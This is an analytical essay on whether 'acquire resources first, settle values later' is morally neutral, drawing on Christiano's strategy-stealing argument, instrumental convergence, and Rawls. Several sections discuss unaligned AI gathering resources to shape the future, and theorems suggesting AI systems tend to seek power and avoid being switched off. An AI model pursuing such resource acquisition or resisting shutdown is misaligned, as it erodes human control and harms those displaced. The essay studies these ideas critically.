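# Is gathering resources a neutral first step? Objections to acquiring first and deciding on values later

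## Gathering resources first and settling values later

The acquire-first strategy is a proposal for how humanity, or some group within it, should approach the long-term future. Its advocates recommend gathering flexible influence now, largely with the help of AI, and deciding later what it is for. Flexible influence means resources, money, power or territory that the holder can choose how to use later. A bank balance is much more flexible than a cathedral, because the cathedral's builders have already decided most of what its stone is for.

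The case for gathering resources first starts from uncertainty about values. People disagree about what a good future would contain, and earlier generations were confident of moral opinions that their descendants rejected. Acting on today's answer may make a mistake permanent, but people who wait without gathering resources may reach a better answer only to find that others own everything needed to act on it. Gathering first seems to avoid both dangers, and its main attraction is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Similarly, a trustee who manages money for a small child cannot tell whether the child will become a surgeon or a monk, and invests so that the adult can choose.

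The argument for gathering resources first comes from competition with rivals who already know what they want. Putting off the choice of values does not by itself lead to acquisition. For example, the research organisation Forethought, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), proposes aiming for "viatopia", which it defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". This also leaves the destination open, but it describes the condition of a whole society and does not require anyone to accumulate resources.

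### The 99-to-1 argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out that argument in 2019. Suppose that unaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those of the people they should serve, control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The AI systems seem to have an advantage. If they want paperclips, everything they do can go toward making paperclips, while the humans are still arguing about what to want. The question is whether the humans can still expect to end up with 99% of the universe's resources.

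Christiano's answer was hopeful. In his argument, the humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and each group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does. The AI holds the remaining 1%, so by symmetry none of the 100 parties should expect to do better than any other. Each ends up with 1% on average, and the humans together with 99%.

This plan depends on humans being able to match the AI's methods. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would win them about as much flexible influence. The name comes from a proof in game theory that, in many symmetric two-player games, the second player has no guaranteed win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the second player's supposed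 winning strategy. Christiano pictured AI systems finding their plans by a method as good as a rival's, rather than copying the rival's moves after seeing them.

Christiano counted shares of resources because he thought present decisions hardly change which futures are possible. That depends mostly on facts about distant stars, and human choices move the date of space colonisation by only decades, which is little compared with the billions of years that astronomical events take. So unless people cause extinction, what they do now mainly changes how much weight different preferences will carry, and preferences carry weight largely because someone who holds them controls resources.

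The mathematics behind the symmetry step comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if the shares depend on what the players do and not on who they are. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. Taylor proved that, for any whole number *k* greater than 1, if a coalition in a symmetric game contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows the policy of those outside it, then it has a policy that yields at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is.

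In the proof, if there are *m* opponents, the coalition forms *k* − 1 groups of *m* players each, and any players left over may do as they like. Each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution that the opponents use. Counting the opponents, there are now *k* matching groups, and by symmetry each has the same expected share. Since all the shares add up to one, the opponents can expect at most 1/*k*, and the coalition gets the rest. Setting *k* to 100 gives Christiano's figures.

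However, a majority cannot always count on a share of the total as large as its share of the players. Suppose five people each pick red or blue. Everyone who picks the more common colour pays one dollar, and those who pick the rarer colour split the takings. Two allies who pick one colour each will beat the other three. The best the three can do is split two and one, so that three people pay a dollar each and two collect $1.50 each. The allies then finish 50 cents ahead and the other three finish 50 cents behind. If the game is rescaled so that the payoffs sum to one, the three have half of the total, which is exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees them. They get less than three-fifths because three people do not divide evenly into pairs. At 99 to 1 the division is exact and the shortfall disappears.

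Other conditions are harder to meet outside mathematics. The shares must add up to a fixed total, so nobody can gain by threatening to destroy part of it. The majority must also know its opponents' policy. Taylor noted that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation, so the majority has to copy its opponents' method of choosing a strategy to suit their situation, and it is not obvious how to infer that method from their behaviour. Taylor could set aside the worry about coordination because the groups act independently, so the majority needs no more unity than the minority already has.

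Christiano did not think the assumption was strictly true. He found no clean argument for it and listed eleven ways it could fail. He still judged it a good enough approximation that people can basically act as if it held, then study the risk from each failure. He added that a large majority has a simpler option than copying, which is to stop the minority from doing harm. Some readers found the eleven possible failures more persuasive than his conclusion.

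### Why the influence has to be flexible

An AI that wants paperclips plans for that goal rather than for influence in general. The humans in the argument have no settled goal, so they cannot adopt the AI's whole plan. They can adopt the part that comes before making paperclips, which is gathering money, energy, computers and territory. When readers pressed Christiano, he said the assumption is that good plans for having a long-term impact translate into plans for acquiring flexible influence. An AI working for an undecided person could get into a good position to affect the world and ask the person later how to use that position.

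The argument assumes that resources are flexible, meaning that they serve almost any goal. If each resource suited only one purpose, humans who matched the AI move for move would finish with 99% of the world's paperclip wire and be unable to use it for anything else. The plan to gather resources first is therefore neutral only if the assumption holds.

Taylor had already noticed that the premise is only roughly true. In an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, she imagined that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and that nobody knows which. Some solar panels absorb green light and others blue, so the amount of power a thousand green panels give their owner depends on which colour the sun turns. For a user who has not made up their mind, Taylor's advice was to match the market's split between the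 two types. If 60% of all panels bought absorb green light, the AI should put 60% of the user's panel budget into green panels and 40% into blue. The user then produces the same percentage of the world's energy under either sun. Taylor thought the same method would work for disagreements about how much the distant future matters, or about which parts of the universe are best to colonise.

It is a sensible rule, and it shows that an undecided acquirer would own a portfolio whose proportions depend on other people's beliefs and wants, rather than a neutral set of resources.

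In a later essay, Christiano described the arrangement using the example of two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could stop competing while they work out what they want, but a real pause would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an edge. So they have AI systems compete for them, making money, fighting wars and keeping them safe, while they think at their own pace. Later, each tells an AI what to do with the resources it has won. Ideally, how Alice thinks would not affect how much she ends up with, and she would reach the same conclusions whoever was winning. Christiano expected any actual version to benefit some people and disadvantage others.

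The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim about what humans could do, which Christiano introduced as a premise for judging schemes to make AI safe. The acquire-first strategy is the further advice that, since humans could gather flexible influence before settling their values, they should. The objection is to this advice and to the claim that people can follow it without taking sides.

### The objection and its three branches

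Critics can grant that money and energy are useful for most purposes. Their complaint is that nobody can gather them on a very large scale without answering some of the questions that the strategy was meant to postpone. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The acquire-first strategy directs people to gather as much flexible influence as they can now, and to choose its purposes after reflection.
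2. Its advocates offer it as neutral: people can adopt it whatever their moral view, and before they have settled on one.
3. The offer fails if any of these is true:
   - (a) the strategy makes sense only to someone who already assumes that more is better;
   - (b) gathering on the scale required wrongs or harms those in its way;
   - (c) gathering weakens some moral views before reflection begins.
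4. At least one of them is true.
5. So the acquire-first strategy is not neutral.

The critic needs only one of the three branches to be true, while a defender has to answer all three or deny that one of them bears on neutrality. As a test case, suppose the trustee tries to enlarge the child's fortune by selling the family farm, buying an apartment building and evicting the tenants to make room for richer ones.

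On branch (a), the critic points out that a child who grows up wanting a quiet life has no use for the tenth million. That is not enough on its own, because the adult can leave the money unspent. The critic has to show that gathering takes time, creates danger or requires giving things up, and that this is worthwhile only for someone who greatly values very large amounts. The 99-to-1 argument is an obvious one to challenge, because its conclusion is about a share of resources. It needs a further assumption about how value grows with resources to show that 99% of the resources would make the future 99% as good as it could be.

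The tenants' complaint belongs to branch (b), and it does not depend on what the child eventually does with the rent. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Joe Carlsmith separates two fears about an AI that wants paperclips. One is that it will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments, and the other is that it will steer the future towards something worthless. To distinguish them, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, what they do in their own backyards is their own business, even if the neighbours think it a waste. Burglary, however, is wrong whatever the burglar plans to do with the stolen goods. On Carlsmith's account, ethics covers how people treat those with different values as well as what they do with spare matter and energy.

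A critic who relies on branch (b) must therefore show that acquisition on the scale proposed resembles the burglary more than the hobby. Buying from willing sellers may wrong no one, and taking a lifeless asteroid displaces no one. The critic must also connect wrongdoing to bias, since a policy might be wrong without favouring any moral view. The critic can reply that anyone who evicts tenants has acted on an answer to the question of what one owes them, which is one of the questions the strategy was supposed to leave open.

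Selling the farm raises the complaint in branch (c). If the child comes to believe that keeping the farm in the family was what mattered, the money may not buy it back, whereas a child who wants to study surgery has lost nothing. This can happen even if the trustee had no opinion about farming. To support this objection to the acquire-first strategy, a critic has to identify which views are disadvantaged and how. Their adherents may end up with a smaller share of influence, there may be fewer adherents, or the thing they valued may be gone. The critic also needs a baseline, because leaving the money alone would favour some views over others too. Finally, the critic has to show that the gathering caused the loss, since it isn't unfair if a moral view loses support because people examined it carefully and rejected it.

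These objections are separate from the practical worry that the strategy will not work. Many people doubt that AI systems can be trusted to gather influence on anyone's behalf, or that humans could match a ruthless competitor. Those doubts are about whether humans would get their 99%, and the three branches apply even if they do. The same fact can support both kinds of criticism. If a scruple slows down the people who have it, a strategist will see a reason why copying might fail, while a critic will see a contest tilted against the scrupulous. More capable AI might resolve the strategist's worry, but it would not help the tenants, because a more capable trustee would evict them sooner.

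## What it means to call resources neutral

Suppose a town council sells the old forest above the town for $10 million and keeps the money in the bank until the residents can agree on what they want. Some eventually decide on a hospital, and the $10 million would pay for most of it. Others want a chapel, which costs $200,000. A third group concludes that the forest was what mattered. The money would buy them many saplings, but no amount of money can replace trees that took four hundred years to grow.

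If the council defends the sale by saying that money is neutral, it could mean any of three things:

- Usefulness: resources are of some use to every moral view.
- Equal usefulness: resources are as useful to one moral view as to any other.
- Harmlessness: gathering resources leaves no moral view worse off.

In the town, the money is neutral only in the sense that it is useful. The chapel's supporters need just a fiftieth of it to do everything they want, and the forest's admirers would have been better off if the council had done nothing.

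The council could also mean that it did not sell the forest to favour anyone. A policy is neutral in aim if nobody adopts it to favour a moral view, and neutral in effect if it leaves every moral view as well placed as before. The council had no opinion about hospitals, chapels or forests, so it can claim neutrality of aim but not of effect.

The usual arguments for the neutrality of resources are arguments for usefulness, but the acquire-first strategy needs more than that. Its advocates promise people who have not settled their values that they will be well placed whatever they conclude. That promise fails for anyone who turns out to value something the gathering has damaged, so the strategy requires harmlessness. It also requires something close to equal usefulness, because everyone bears the losses that gathering causes. If a plan greatly extends what the hospital's supporters can do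 and barely helps the chapel's supporters, and both groups lose the forest, then the chapel's supporters have lost it mostly for someone else's benefit. Moral views do differ in this way, since some are proportional (the value of resources grows in proportion to their amount) and others are satiable (more resources stop helping beyond some point).

### Why almost any goal makes resources worth having

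The best-known of these arguments comes from attempts to predict what machines with unknown goals would do. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and improve their own workings. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and thought they would be present unless designers deliberately counteracted them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both even though neither is part of the game.

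Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom includes resources largely on physical grounds, because with mature technology, time, space, matter and energy "could be processed to serve almost any goal". Even an agent with modest goals can use a lot of them. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build computers that plan the planet's affairs and defences that protect it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check its count repeatedly.

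However, Bostrom's paperclip case depends on the condition that gathering more has no relevant drawback for the agent, and what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent values. Bostrom made this point about technology with the example of handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms made cloth more cheaply but threatened to make the weavers' skills worthless, so the weavers may have had good reason to resist. Bostrom concluded that better technology is a widely shared goal only if we judge its benefits and drawbacks by a particular agent's values. The same is true of resources, because a buyer who values a forest only for its timber will not count the loss of anything else in it as a drawback.

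A claim that holds for almost any goal can also fail for some moral views, because a goal that is rare among possible machines can be an ordinary part of human ethics. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible under "pathological cases". That may be reasonable in a survey of every mind an engineer could build, but people have often admired restraint. Bostrom himself includes "renunciation of material acquisitiveness" in a list of values that people associate with wisdom and that a superintelligence need not share.

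This example is compatible with a weaker claim about the usefulness of resources. People who want a forest left alone may need money to buy it, or influence to stop a council from selling it. Bostrom's agent with one precious planet has the same reason to want defences. So if people received resources without damage to anything they valued, those with nearly any moral view would have some use for them.

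### What the formal results prove

In assessing the convergence thesis, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) separates the claim that resources would be valuable to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would probably help Gallow achieve his ends, but he does not try to become a billionaire because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the same distinction with a bank robbery. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

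To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires. We expect every possible world to satisfy Sia equally well. Each world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and learning how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes any other. Gallow proved that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two, such as seizing a mine or leaving it alone.

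Gallow did find that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires in many cases, and towards choices that give her more choices later. None of these amounts to a general bias towards acquiring resources. Sharadin reaches a similarly sceptical view for a different reason in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments like Bostrom's depend on an account of what it is to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that the accounts philosophers have offered do not support a dangerous kind of convergence.

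Of Gallow's results, the bias towards later choices comes closest to a case for option value. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends as soon as she takes one. If we have no reason to think she favours any particular prize, there is a one in ten chance that the first is her favourite, so she waits nine times out of ten. This resembles the advice to keep one's options open, but in the game Sia loses nothing by waiting and deprives nobody else of a prize. Outside the game, a larger menu takes longer to choose from, and Gallow adds that people with smaller menus may resent it. The bias also doesn't reliably favour safety. If surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to further choices and the safe option ends the game, Sia may well prefer the roulette.

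These results concern machines, and random desires are a poor stand-in for human moral views. Most people want health, knowledge and security, which all take resources, so even odds probably understate how useful resources are to them. But one of Gallow's distinctions applies directly to moral views. Gallow calls a decision "small world" when its outcomes are described without the choices that produced them, as they are in many formal arguments. If only the final prize counts, extra options cannot make the outcome worse. In a "grand world" decision, the description includes how the agent got there, and infinitely many possible desires would make any given available act uniquely best.

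In the council's sale, only someone who did not care about the forest would find "the town has $10 million" and "the town has $10 million and has felled its forest" equally good. Someone who wants to prove that gathering resources suits every moral view has to decide whether the felling is part of the outcome. If they include it, the proof fails for people who value the forest. Leaving it out means assuming, without argument, that the felling does no harm.

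Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. Tarsney treats an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. One position gives more power than another if it offers everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position improves on the other in every direction, so that the agent can do slightly better than anything the other position allows, the agent chooses it with probability 1. This holds for agents that maximise expected value and are not indifferent between all outcomes.

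That comes close to proving that resources are useful. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power can work this way, but says that treating them this way involves "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices close off something that another choice would have left open. The improvement for each goal can also be as small as you like. An inheritance that raised a would-be surgeon's chance of success from 10% to 90%, and a would-be monk's from 50% to 51%, could satisfy Tarsney's condition, so meeting the condition does not show that a resource is equally useful for every goal.

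Tarsney also considered looser definitions, which compare how wide a range of outcomes someone can influence without asking which outcomes they are. Under the strongest of these, a random agent is still more likely to choose the more powerful position, though it is no longer certain to. But some pairs of positions cannot be ranked even this way, as a version of Tarsney's proof with four possible futures shows. In one position, you may strike out any one future, and the remaining three are equally likely. In the other, you may make any one future three times as likely as each of the rest, which gives it a probability of one half and leaves each of the others with one sixth. The chance of an acceptable future then depends on what you want:

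| | Only one future is unacceptable | Only one future is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Strike out one future | 100% | 33% |
| Make one future three times as likely | 83% | 50% |

Someone who fears one particular disaster should want the power to rule outcomes out, while someone who hopes for one particular paradise should want the power to make an outcome more likely. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can be used to predict what an agent will probably choose without some knowledge of the agent's goals. This matters for the advice that an undecided person should gather as much flexible influence as possible, because there are different kinds of influence, and deciding which kind is "more" can require knowing what the person wants it for.

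A puzzle from Thorstad leads to the same difficulty. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, on most ways of assigning rewards to states, a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power. They took this as a reason to expect AI systems to avoid being switched off, since an AI that is off has no options. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. Replying that a thousand ways of counting sheep are hardly better than one requires a judgment about which differences between options matter, and moral views disagree about that. For example, someone who misses the fields that a suburb replaced may not see its thousand building plots as a thousand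 different options, as a developer would.

The problem of ranking positions shrinks as an agent nears absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such power is useful for almost any goal. But this is also the case in which it is hardest to believe that gathering resources is harmless, which counts against calling it neutral. Tarsney points out that one person's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who asked for different toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and will not defer, however, one person can have the power to get an outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it.

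Omohundro's thesis similarly holds that systems will prefer to acquire resources early, partly because this gives them "a first mover advantage in preventing others from using them" (*Rational agents have universal drives*). Bostrom also warned that an agent that starts late may find that competitors have already secured everything within reach. Resources are therefore useful to their owner partly because others lose the use of them.

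### Rawls and the primary goods

Political philosophers debated a closely related idea in the 1970s. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it or their own idea of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that this "veil of ignorance" is meant to make their judgment impartial. But people who do not know what they want cannot compare one society with another. Rawls therefore supposed that they would want "primary goods", which include liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He thought it rational to want these whatever else one wants, and to prefer more of them to less.

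In both Rawls's argument and the acquire-first strategy, people who do not yet know their values secure all-purpose means first. Rawls's critics replied that the means were not all-purpose. In 1972 Michael Teitelman complained that Rawls had built an individualistic picture of human nature into his description of the people choosing, so unsurprisingly they chose an individualistic society. Thomas Nagel objected the following year that primary goods are not equally valuable to every conception of the good, since they help with many private plans of life but do less for someone who thinks people can live well only within a certain kind of community. Adrian Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, summarises Nagel's worry as one about commitment, because people behind the veil may agree to social arrangements that turn out to violate their deepest convictions once it lifts.

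Adina Schwartz, also in 1973, gave the example of someone who discovers after the veil lifts that she is a socialist. She might think that a good life consists of worthwhile work done with others, and that wanting more wealth than one needs gets in its way. Behind the veil she preferred more wealth to less, like everybody else, and helped choose principles to suit that preference. If she now earns $60,000 and would have been content with $30,000, she can give half of it away, but her workmates still want promotions, her employer still organises the workshop for output, and few people have time for the shared life she values. She would have done better with less wealth, among people less interested in it, so her earlier preference for more has harmed her by her own standards.

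Nagel's objection denies equal usefulness, while Schwartz's also denies harmlessness. Neither has to deny that the socialist can find something to do with $60,000.

Rawls had already accepted in *A Theory of Justice* that some people might not want more of the primary goods, perhaps for religious reasons. He thought it was still rational to ask for more while not knowing whether one is such a person, because nobody has to accept a larger share. This answers the concern about the socialist's own income, but Schwartz's complaint was about the society she lives in.

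In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), Rawls replied more fully to the charge of bias. He held that we owe fairness to persons, and only loosely speaking to their conceptions of the good. A just society gives its members equal liberty to form communities and live as they think best. If some ways of life still fail to attract followers, that does not mean the society has treated anyone unfairly. Rawls also changed his account of primary goods. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999) describes them as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life, so the case for them no longer rests on what any rational person would want.

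Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect in his later work. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), he tried to correct the impression that his theory was "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism". There and in *Political Liberalism* (2005), he argued that a just state can avoid setting out to favour any doctrine about how to live. He thought it hopeless to seek neutrality of effect too, because any constitution will influence which doctrines last and gain followers over the generations.

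Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, defended Rawls and other liberals along similar lines. He distinguished three versions of the charge that the liberal state favours individualistic lives, and argued that each misinterprets liberal theory. On his reading, liberal neutrality governs how a state justifies its policies. A state should not defend a policy by ranking some ways of life above others, but it need not ensure that they all do equally well. Kymlicka still thought the critics had raised important questions about the relationship between state, society and culture, which both sides had ignored.

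### Which answers carry over

The defence of Rawls supports the claim that resources are useful for many ways of life, including communal ones. Communes and monasteries need land and buildings, so wealth can benefit people who are not acquisitive. An advocate of gathering resources first can argue that flexible influence is useful in the same way.

Advocates of acquiring first will find it harder to borrow the reply that fairness is owed to persons. Rawls's citizens share out primary goods under principles that they would all accept in a fair choice. Those principles guarantee everyone equal basic liberties, and they allow inequalities of income only if the worst-off benefit and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. Under the acquire-first strategy, each group gathers what it can, with no comparable rule about shares. Advocates could add such a rule, and perhaps should, but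 the strategy's fairness would then depend on that rule and not, as they had claimed, on the neutrality of resources.

They could also follow Rawls's revised account and say that free and reflective people need flexible influence to choose their own values. That may well be true of people who want to choose them. But a monk who has taken a vow of obedience thinks a good life involves giving up some of that freedom, so he can reasonably regard the proposal as one moral ideal among others.

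Gathering resources can certainly be neutral in aim, since someone can do it without intending to favour any view. Rawls could settle for neutrality of aim because he was describing how a state may justify its laws to people who already disagree. He did not promise them that every way of life would be equally easy to pursue afterwards. Advocates of acquiring first promise roughly that to people who do not yet know what they will value. If the strategy closes off the life those people eventually choose, it will help them little that nobody intended this.

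Piper noticed that the critics' objections assume that the people behind the veil are mature persons with continuing lives, who will later live in the society they have chosen and may regret the choice. A follower of Rawls could reject that assumption, because the original position is a thought experiment and nobody goes on to live with a choice made in it. Nobody can reject it in the case of gathering first, because those who gather now really are the people, or the ancestors of the people, who will decide later what the gathering was for. Schwartz's socialist is thus a more serious problem for this strategy than she was for Rawls.

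Rawls's point that nobody has to accept more is weakest here. A citizen can decline extra income, and she can often ignore what her neighbours do with theirs. But acquiring first means gathering resources on a scale that changes the surroundings everyone shares. In the 99-to-1 argument, a group that concludes it wants very little can leave its own 1% of the resources unspent, but it can't stop others from using the other 99%. If the other groups have covered the plains with power stations and taken the nearby asteroids apart for metal, that group has to live among the results.

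An advocate could answer that people cannot opt out of ordinary economic growth either, since nobody can decline to live in a world with cars and telephones. The comparison is fair, although people who disliked cars were not usually told that cars were neutral. A better answer is that some resources are so remote from people's homes and plans that taking them would not change anyone's surroundings. The claim that acquisition is harmless is easiest to defend for these resources, at least against the complaint that people cannot opt out.

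## How much more is worth on different moral views

Nearly all the resources that humanity could ever reach are remote. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a civilisation from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, and as far as anyone knows, people's homes and plans depend on only one of them. Even if taking the rest would harm no one, it would take effort and involve risk, and critics say that only an aggregative view gives a strong enough reason to do it. An aggregative view adds up value across lives, places and times, so that large numbers can outweigh everything else.

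### Three value curves and a gamble

Let *r* be the share of all reachable resources that a group gathers and uses, from 0 to 1, and let *V* be the value of the result according to some moral view. Here are three simple ways in which *V* can depend on *r*:

- Proportional: *V* = *r*. Twice the resources, well used, are worth twice as much.
- Satiable: *V* = *r*/*s* until *r* reaches a limit *s*, and *V* = 1 from then on.
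- Negative: *V* = −*r*. Using resources brings suffering in proportion, and nothing makes up for it.

Suppose the limit *s* is one-billionth of reachable resources, or about twenty galaxies, which is generous for a view with modest aims. The group must choose between a guaranteed one-millionth of those resources (about 20,000 galaxies) and a 1% chance of getting all of them, with a 99% chance of getting nothing.

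| | Sure one-millionth | 1% chance of everything | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.000001 | 0.01 | The gamble, by 10,000 to 1 |
| Satiable | 1 | 0.01 | The sure share, by 1 to 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.000001 | −0.01 | The sure share, as the smaller expected loss |

Someone who wants to maximise expected resources has to take the gamble, because a 1% chance of everything is, in expectation, 10,000 times as much as one-millionth. Only the proportional view implies the same choice. So anyone who maximises expected resources is already making a proportional judgement, even if they have not yet settled on a moral view.

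The 99-to-1 argument contains a similar gamble. Each party gets 1% of the universe on average, which could mean that every party holds 1% or that one party takes everything and each has an equal chance of winning. A group that values resources in proportion to their amount should be indifferent between these futures. A group with a satiable view gets all it wants in the first, but has a 99% chance of getting nothing in the second unless the winner shares its values.

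Gathering more resources can put at risk what a group already has, though an advocate can say that the strategy doesn't recommend gambling and that nobody has to use the extra. Suppose a group already has its one-billionth, and trying to get the rest carries a 1% risk of losing everything but otherwise succeeds completely. The attempt lowers expected value from 1 to 0.99 on the satiable view and raises it from one-billionth to 0.99 on the proportional view.

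Mild satiety is not enough to change the answer, so the critic shouldn't overstate this point. If value grew with the square root of resources, so that people needed four times as much to do twice as well, the gamble would still be worth ten times as much as the other option. The gamble is also better on a satiable view with a high limit, as it is on the proportional view. The two options tie when the limit is one ten-thousandth of everything, and above that the gamble is better. A person who refuses it has to think that a very small part of the universe is enough to do nearly all the good worth doing.

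### Adding up possible lives

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) makes the classic argument that a small part would not be enough. It estimates what humanity loses by colonising space later rather than sooner. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to run 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. On those figures, about 10<sup>38</sup> possible human lives are lost for each century of delay, or 10<sup>29</sup> for each second. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he also gave a lower estimate of more than ten trillion possible lives lost per second, assuming ten billion biological humans around an average star.

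Bostrom thought the argument would persuade utilitarians, who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce, and also people who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided they give each good life the same weight however many others there are and whenever it is lived. They can relax these conditions somewhat, as long as a significant part of what they value adds up in this way.

Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. According to the wiki article *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than the loss from delay, which is closer to the fear behind acquiring first.

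All of this depends on adding up lives, because one person can use only so much. Bostrom remarked that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. Harry Frankfurt had argued for a similar principle in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether some have more than others. Critics have replied that a doctrine of sufficiency must also give some priority to those who are worse off, but even with that change, more money for the same person would stop mattering at some point.

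But Frankfurt's limit applies to each person, so it limits the total only if the number of people is also limited. Ten billion people need a fixed amount for each to have enough. If it would be better still to create another ten billion who also have enough, the amount worth having doubles, and it keeps growing as long as there is room for more people. Someone can therefore firmly believe in sufficiency for individuals and still hold a proportional view about galaxies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes the related point that giving one person more of the same thing helps less and less, but saving a third person's life does not seem to matter less when we have already saved two.

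Many philosophers reject the step from valuing enough for each person to valuing more people. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. A person who never exists does not miss out on anything, so failing to create them wrongs no one. By that standard, it would be no loss if nearly all of Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> lives never existed.

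Bostrom considered what someone should do if their duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive will live long enough to use distant resources, human extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a huge disaster, but he thought it comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. The loss becomes astronomical again if there is even a 1% chance that some living people will reach the age of space colonies, and if they could keep turning resources into longer lives and greater mental powers without sharply diminishing returns. This version of the argument doesn't require any new people, but it assumes that individuals could never have enough, which Frankfurt denied.

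Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives think it is bad to create miserable ones. The philosopher Teruji Thomas describes this combination, known as the Asymmetry, as the view that we ought to avoid creating additional bad lives but are not required to create good ones. He also reviews how hard it is to build this view into a complete theory, especially under uncertainty. On its simplest version, a colony with a trillion good lives and a thousand terrible ones is bad overall, because only the terrible lives count. If the proportion of terrible lives stays the same as colonies multiply, the result is the negative curve, even though nearly everybody is doing well. Someone who expects settlers to take a great deal of suffering into space, as Brian Tomasik does, will more readily conclude that the curve is negative.

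A technical reply brings some of these views closer to the proportional one. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, studied moral views that do not simply add up contributions. Average utilitarianism, for example, judges a world by its average welfare, so it seems to give no reason to want more people. But the average has to include everyone our choices cannot affect, such as people in the past and perhaps aliens. In a talk on the result, *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, Tarsney imagined 10<sup>100</sup> such individuals with an average welfare of zero. Suppose we can add either ten people with a welfare of 10 each or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. The ten have the higher average among themselves, but the thousand raise the average of the whole universe ten times as much, because their total welfare is ten times as large. Someone who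 wants the highest average should therefore choose the larger total, as would someone who simply adds up welfare.

This shows that fewer people can refuse the gamble than it first appears. But it does not affect people who think that each person needs only enough and that there is no reason to create more people, because they do not compare averages or totals for the universe.

### How *No Easy Eutopia* sorts moral views

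Moorhouse and MacAskill went through the possibilities more systematically, in an essay published by Forethought. They set the value of human extinction at 0 and the value of a "best feasible future", one that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, at 1. A future has a value of one half if it is exactly as good as an even gamble between those two. They then sorted views by how the greatest achievable value grows with resources:

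- On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value. This is the proportional view.
- On a superlinear view, doubling the resources more than doubles the value.
- On a sublinear view, doubling the resources less than doubles the value, though it may keep rising forever.
- On a bounded view, value can never pass some fixed ceiling. A satiable view is a bounded view with a ceiling low enough to reach.

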